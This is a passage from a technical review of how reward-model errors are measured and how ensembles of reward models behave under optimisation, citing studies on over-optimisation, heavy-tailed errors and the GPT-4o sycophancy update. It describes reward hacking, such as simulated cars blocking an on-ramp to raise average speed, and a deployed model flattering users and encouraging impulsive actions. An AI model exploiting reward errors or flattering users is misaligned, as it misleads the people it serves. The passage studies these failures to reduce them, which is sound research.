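STARC also helps with combining candidates on different scales. One version of it measures the angle between canonical rewards. Suppose every candidate is within an angle θ of the true reward, with θ below 90 degrees. If u is the canonical true reward scaled to length 1 and xᵢ are the canonical candidates, then xᵢ·u ≥ |xᵢ| cos θ for each i. For any positive weights wᵢ,

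(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)·u ≥ cos θ Σᵢ wᵢ|xᵢ| ≥ cos θ |Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ|,

so the weighted sum is within θ of the true reward too. Rescaling a candidate can still change which policy the average recommends, but it cannot push the average outside this cone, so the same guarantee on the relative loss applies.

Computing any of these distances requires the true reward or a trusted substitute, so Gleave and colleagues see benchmarks as their main use. If a benchmark's substitute reward is at EPIC distance 0.05 from the true reward, any learned reward at distance 0.1 from the substitute is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

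### When the learned reward is never too high

A learner without access to the true reward can still control the errors on its own future visits by making sure that it never overestimates. Zhao and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind. Suppose that

- r̂(s,a) ≤ r(s,a) at every state-action pair;
- some policy π loses at most ε̄ under the true reward, and its values under r and r̂ differ by at most ε₁;
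- the learned policy π̂ is within η of the best value under r̂.

Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − η ≥ V(π) − ε₁ − η ≥ V(π\*) − ε̄ − ε₁ − η.

The first step holds because the learned reward is never too high, and the others apply the remaining assumptions in turn. The loss is at most ε₁ + η + ε̄. Zhao and colleagues count ε̄ twice in their bound, but the chain shows that once is enough. All three are errors in total value, so the horizon does not multiply them again.

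In the cupboard example, replacing the learned reward of 1.1 with −5 increases the sup-norm error from 1.1 to 5 but eliminates the loss. Underestimating a place's reward makes the robot avoid that place, which causes no loss if some good policy doesn't need to go there.

The learner does not have to know which policy π is, because the argument holds for every policy. If the recordings cover the best policy well, ε₁ and ε̄ can both be small. If they cover only cleaning the hall, the learner may have to rate the kitchen so low that the guarantee comes from the hall policy, for which ε̄ is 7. Lowering every learned reward by a constant c would trivially satisfy the first condition, but it could increase ε₁ by as much as c/(1−γ).

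The result suggests another way to combine candidates, which is to take the lowest candidate reward at each state-action pair. If the true reward is one of the candidates, this minimum is never too high. If all the candidates are also within ε of the true reward, the minimum is too low by at most ε anywhere, and its optimal policy loses at most ε/(1−γ), half the usual limit. The improvement depends on realizability, meaning that the true reward is among the candidates. Otherwise, every candidate could be too high for the cupboard, and so would the minimum.

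### Average accuracy near a reference policy

People often design rewards with typical behaviour in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible substitute for short commutes because, when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But the automated cars can raise the average speed by blocking an on-ramp, which keeps the highway clear while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The error in the reward then has no useful upper limit, so Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions based on the largest error.

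They require only that the proxy, meaning the reward the agent optimises, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the visits of a base policy b. A reward that fits data from the base policy well meets this condition. Let J(π) be (1−γ) times the value of π, let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward over the base policy's visits, and let Ĵ and σ̂ be the same quantities for the proxy. Then

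(J(π) − J(b))/σ ≥ (1/ρ) [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(b))/σ̂ − √((1−ρ²) χ²)].

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. It is the average of d_π(s,a)/d_b(s,a) − 1 over the new policy's visits.

The inequality follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a part that doesn't. Shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's visits, and call them z for the true reward and ẑ for the proxy. Then ẑ = ρz + √(1−ρ²) u, where u also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z. Solving for z and averaging over the new policy's visits gives

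E_π[z] = (E_π[ẑ] − √(1−ρ²) E_π[u])/ρ.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits E_π[u] to √χ², which completes the proof.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.63 standard deviations. Once χ² exceeds about 5.3, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. A policy that spends 90% of its time in a cupboard where the base policy spends 0.1% has a χ² of more than 800.

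The theorem needs a penalty on visits rather than on action probabilities, because small changes in behaviour add up. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a 1% chance per step of entering a room it can never leave spends about half its discounted time there. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, with few exceptions, limits on changes in action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In their simulation of insulin dosing, limiting those changes did not produce a policy better than the base policy, but limiting changes in visits did.

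Correlation also has a weakness, because it changes when a reward is shaped, though not when it is scaled or shifted. If the robot chooses its actions at random, the correlation between its true reward and the shaped one is only about 0.03, although the two rewards rank all policies identically. Canonicalising the rewards first would avoid this problem, but the theorem would then apply to the canonical rewards and their standard deviations.

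### Errors with heavy tails

Systems that train language models on human feedback usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model. This divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P is the probability of an output under the new model and Q is its probability under the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the reward errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

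The proof uses a policy that makes huge errors slightly more common. Suppose that under the base model an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. A new policy produces errors above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. These errors average 1.5t, so they add 15 to the average proxy reward whatever t is. The table shows the divergence this requires. It also shows the divergence when an error exceeds t with probability e^(−t) under the base model, where the same change adds about 10.

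| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Using 10 million divided by t instead would add 15 million to the average, and the divergence would still shrink towards zero as t grows. If the true utility has a light tail, a policy this close to the base model cannot be much better than the base model. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true utility does not improve.

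A penalty on χ² avoids the problem in this example, because χ² rises as the KL divergence falls. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a small χ² limits the average error if the error has finite variance under the base policy. But if errors exceed t with probability 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and χ² shrinks towards zero along with the KL divergence.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty lets the true utility grow without limit if the errors and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution. Outcomes with utility between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with variance 4, and all others have no error. Selecting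 outcomes with ever higher proxy reward then brings the average utility towards 1, because the highest proxy rewards come from outcomes with modest utility and very large errors. Among these, outcomes with utility near 1 dominate the selection because they need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy reward, so the limit is not zero, as Kwa and colleagues state.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models for language. The models' scores for 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring texts found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a low KL divergence. Producing the best text from the search 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest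 but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. A trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both exceed the cap. Kwa and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that harmful policies with low divergence exist, and training may not find them.

### Choosing a measure

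The right measure depends on what the learner knows and on how far the new policy may depart from familiar behaviour.

| Use | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for any dynamics, with a meaningful unit of reward | Sup-norm | An error limit at every state-action pair |
| Diagnosing why a particular policy failed | Visit-weighted error | The true reward wherever the two policies go |
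| Testing a learning algorithm in a known environment | STARC | The true reward, and at least samples of the transitions |
| Comparing rewards before the environment is known | EPIC | The true reward or a substitute, and broad coverage |
| Planning from recorded demonstrations | One-sided error | Underestimates wherever data are scarce |
| Improving an existing policy | Correlation with a χ² limit | Accuracy on that policy's visits |

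For inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, the one-sided measure is usually the most practical. It allows large errors in unfamiliar places as long as they are underestimates, and a learner can aim to underestimate the reward there without knowing its true value. But the measure cannot resolve the ambiguity within the feasible set.

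## What happens when combined rewards are optimised in practice

Most experiments on optimising an uncertain reward come from training language models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers fit it to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

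Comparisons can tell a learner more than demonstrations do, because people also judge answers that a good writer would never produce. The usual method assumes that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

which is the Boltzmann model with two options. With enough comparisons, these probabilities determine the rewards of all answers to a prompt up to a constant, whereas an optimal expert's behaviour leaves a large feasible set. The horizon also drops out. Developers usually treat a whole answer as one action, so the limit of 2ε/(1−γ) on the loss becomes 2ε. The difficulty is that people compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could write, and optimisation favours answers whose scores are too high.

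### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward falls. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, then used the gold model's scores to measure the effect of optimising a proxy.

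They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the original model. For best-of-n, the change in the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

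Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. They first proved a limit for a simplified model, in which the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original policy is at most

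σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part of the limit that involves M has a simple explanation. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the learner has no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. At best it finds the top answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows no faster than √(2 ln N). If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data adds only 37%.

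They then ran the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the results show that the peak score grows very slowly with M without establishing the exact formula. The good fit also doesn't confirm the explanation, because the proof treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, whereas a reward model is useful only because it generalises from one answer to similar ones.

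Both studies optimise one learned reward at a time, so they do not show which way of combining candidate rewards is best. They do show that a learned reward can be accurate enough to choose among ten answers but not among ten thousand.

### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, usually by the variance of the scores. A developer can optimise the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

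In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared these rules on 120 mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. Five models then judged the answers. Following the best single judge gave a correct answer to 9 problems, the mean gave 12, and the minimum and the penalised mean each gave 13. A difference of one problem is too small to show that the two cautious rules beat the mean. The evidence for using several judges is a little stronger. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

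Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found larger gains in earlier experiments, reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models from the same base model on the same data, varying only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When best-of-n sampling chose from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. With noise, optimising the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

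The cautious rules also helped in reinforcement learning, where either one prevented over-optimisation when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, this required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. When the labels were noisy, the variance between the five models rose about 2.5-fold if the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% if it was trained with the variance penalty. Optimising the mean apparently led the policy to answers that some of the models scored too highly.

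Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less reason to prefer caution. They used human preference data and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, by pretraining five base models and fine-tuning each of them five times. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with the mean of five models produced these win rates against the original policy, as judged by a larger reward model:

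| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models fine-tuned from one base model | 87.3% |
| Five models with separately pretrained bases | 90% |

Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on the summarisation task. The source of the ensemble's diversity mattered more than the rule for combining its scores. Models fine-tuned from the same base tended to overrate the same answers, so combining their scores corrected these errors less well than combining scores from models with different bases.

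These experiments test a narrower rule than maximin, because the minimum rule takes the lowest score for each answer separately. Suppose two reward models give answer a scores of 1 and 0, answer b scores of 0 and 1, and answer c a score of 0.4 each. The minimum rule picks c, but a maximin policy chooses a or b with equal probability and averages 0.5 under either model. Like maximin, the minimum rule is also sensitive to constants that the data cannot determine, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training term that pushes the scores of each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

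### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Even the ensembles with separately pretrained bases failed when all five models made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so neither averaging the scores nor penalising disagreement could prevent them.

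Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families each judged whether an answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and the average of their judgements served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

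A short formula shows how much correlation costs. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J/(1 + (J−1)ρ)

is the number of independent judges that would do equally well. In another of their audits, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited supply of similarly correlated judges would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

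They also proved that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect a shared error. For any set of scores, if the true quality of an answer were higher by h and every judge's error were lower by h, the scores and the disagreement between them would be the same, but the shared error would be different. Finding a shared error therefore takes outside information, such as the known solutions to the mathematics problems, which is a reason not to rely on agreement alone.

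Averaging has the same limit, since it does not remove any bias in the average reward that a training process produces. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that, as n grows, a policy optimised for the mean of n reward models from one training process performs more and more like a policy optimised for that process's average reward.

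### How cautious the reward should be

The three ensemble rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary change the probabilities of the possible rewards but charge it for moving far from the original ones. The resulting score for an answer is

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the plausible rewards and β sets the adversary's cost. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the formula becomes μ − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty.

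Suppose four reward models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it −3. The mean is 1 and the minimum is −3. The table compares the exact formula with the variance penalty, using the sample variance of 5.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −9 |

The two agree when caution is mild, but a strong variance penalty can push the combined score far below every model's score. The penalty is also hard to estimate. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend the mean when a strong KL penalty already restricts the policy, and the minimum when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. They ran no experiments, so this advice rests on the derivation and earlier results.

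Some evidence for discounting uncertain rewards comes from simpler environments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gave a reward less weight when an ensemble disagreed about it or when human ratings varied widely. In grid worlds, this led to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits errors in the reward. The result supports discounting where disagreement reveals the errors, but an agent in a grid world has far fewer ways than a language model to find errors that the whole ensemble shares.

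Caution can also increase reward exploitation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined reasoning models trained first on stored data and then on their own new attempts. Keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage could make it exploit the reward more in the second. This differs from lowering uncertain scores because it restricts the policy without changing the errors in the reward.

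### Opposed rewards and diverse answers

Averaging can also remove information that a learner needs. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with a small model that writes whole numbers. One reward was 1 if every number in an answer had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if every number had the opposite parity, and 0 if the answer mixed the two. The other reward was the negative of the first, so their average was zero for every answer, and ordinary training on that average taught the model nothing.

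Their alternative, ROSA, draws several answers and several rewards. For each reward, it counts only the best answer's score, then averages these scores over the rewards. One good answer per reward is enough, so the policy benefits from covering different possibilities. In the test with opposed rewards, the model learned to give each kind of answer about half the time.

ROSA in effect learns a lottery. Suppose reward 1 has probability 0.6 and accepts only answer a, while reward 2 has probability 0.4 and accepts only answer b. With two answers per draw, ROSA maximises

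0.6 (1 − (1−x)²) + 0.4 (1 − x²),

where x is the probability of giving answer a. The maximum is at x = 0.6, so the policy picks each answer exactly as often as its reward is likely to be the true one. With eight answers per draw, x falls to about 0.51.

| Policy | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that at least one of two is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always a (optimal for the average reward) | 60% | 60% |
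| a with probability 0.6, otherwise b | 52% | 76% |

The value of diversity therefore depends on whether someone can try two answers and keep the better one. If so, the lottery is clearly preferable. If the first answer is final, averaging is still best, as the proof about expected loss shows. Diversity leaves expected reward unchanged only when the answers in the mixture have equal average rewards. This holds in GX-Chen and colleagues' examples with equally likely rewards, but they present diversity as never lowering expected reward.

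One example used mathematics problems and four rewards, each given only for correct answers within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall as ordinary training.

Another test more closely resembles an ensemble of unreliable reward models. Each mathematics problem had eight judges, each of which accepted only answers that matched its own solution. Either six, three or one of the eight had the correct solution, and the learner did not know which judges were correct. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than training on the mean, the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation of the judges' scores. Models trained with ROSA also did better on AIME 2025 competition problems when allowed several attempts.

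However, the test puts the cautious rules at a severe disadvantage. The table gives the score of a correct answer under each rule. An answer that no judge accepts scores 0 under every rule.

| Judges with the correct solution | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 |

If any of the eight judges is wrong, no answer can satisfy them all, so the minimum score is always zero and gives the learner no signal. When most judges are wrong, subtracting the standard deviation makes a correct answer score worse than one that every judge rejects. This result is good evidence against requiring unreliable judges to agree, but it provides little evidence about cautious rules when the judges' scores differ only moderately.

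ROSA gives some indirect support to combining policies, since its best policy is a mixture of the answers that different rewards favour. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several expert networks within a reward model, and describes earlier work that averages the parameters of separately trained reward models, but both approaches combine rewards rather than policies. None of the experiments described here trains a separate policy for each reward and compares a lottery over those policies, or a merged policy, with a policy trained on the average reward.

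### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deployed systems often combine rewards for several goals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

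OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

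A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can reverse a policy's choice. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0 and 1. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1−w, the honest answer scores 1−w in total and the flattering one scores 0.6(1−w) + w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A slight increase in w around that point can therefore change which answer the policy chooses, even though the main signal still has most of the weight and its scores have not changed.

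Taking the lower of the two signals would not help here, because the honest answer would score 0 and the flattering one 0.6. Taking the minimum can protect against an overestimate when several models estimate the same reward. But user approval and honesty are different goals, so a low score for one is not evidence that the other score is too high.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar information. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a test with a small number of users, where the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

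The episode supports the warning that adding a reasonable reward to a weighted sum can make the outcome worse, but it does not show how much of the change the new signal caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and gives neither the weights nor the results of training without the new signal. OpenAI also reports no comparison with other ways of combining rewards, so the episode does not show whether maximin, a lottery or an agreement rule would have done better.

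### The largest error goes unmeasured

These experiments report average gold scores, win rates, accuracy, or the variance of the errors, but not the largest reward error, ε. They show which rules worked in particular settings, but not whether a learned reward was ever accurate enough for the 2ε bound to be useful.

The bound does apply to this kind of training. A KL penalty takes the same value whichever reward is correct, so replacing the true reward with the learned one changes the penalised objective of any policy by at most ε. The three-term decomposition then limits the loss in that objective to 2ε, however weak the penalty is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead bound the change in true reward using the root-mean-square error over the original model's answers. This error is much easier to estimate, but in the worst case they multiply it by

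exp(2B/λ)/λ,

where B is the largest absolute score and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, the multiplier is nearly 5 billion. They also point out that fitting comparisons perfectly does not keep the reward error small. If one answer is always preferred to another, a reward model can keep widening the gap between their scores without getting any comparison wrong.

For best-of-n sampling, the reward theorem needs a limit only on the errors for the n answers. If the largest of these is εₙ, the chosen answer is worse than the best of the n by at most 2εₙ. Afrin and Shihab proved that if the errors have light tails with variance scale v, the expected loss is at most

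2√(2v ln n).

This bound is about 5.3√v for 32 answers and about 8.5√v for 8,192. The guarantee therefore weakens as the search covers more answers, even though the reward model stays the same. Heavy-tailed errors could make it weaken much faster.

They also tried to certify a limit from data without assuming a particular distribution of errors. With 80 pairs of answers, the certificate was valid but gave no more information than the known range of the scores. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

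Existing experiments could provide part of the missing measurement. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts with both the gold model and the proxies. They could put the scores on a common scale, remove the arbitrary constant for each prompt, and report the largest error among these roughly one million answers. That figure would be only a lower bound on ε, because training can lead to answers outside the sample.

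It would also measure distance from the gold model rather than from what people want. Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families that could each serve as a gold standard. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended tasks, the choice of gold model may therefore affect the measured error and possibly the ranking of the methods.
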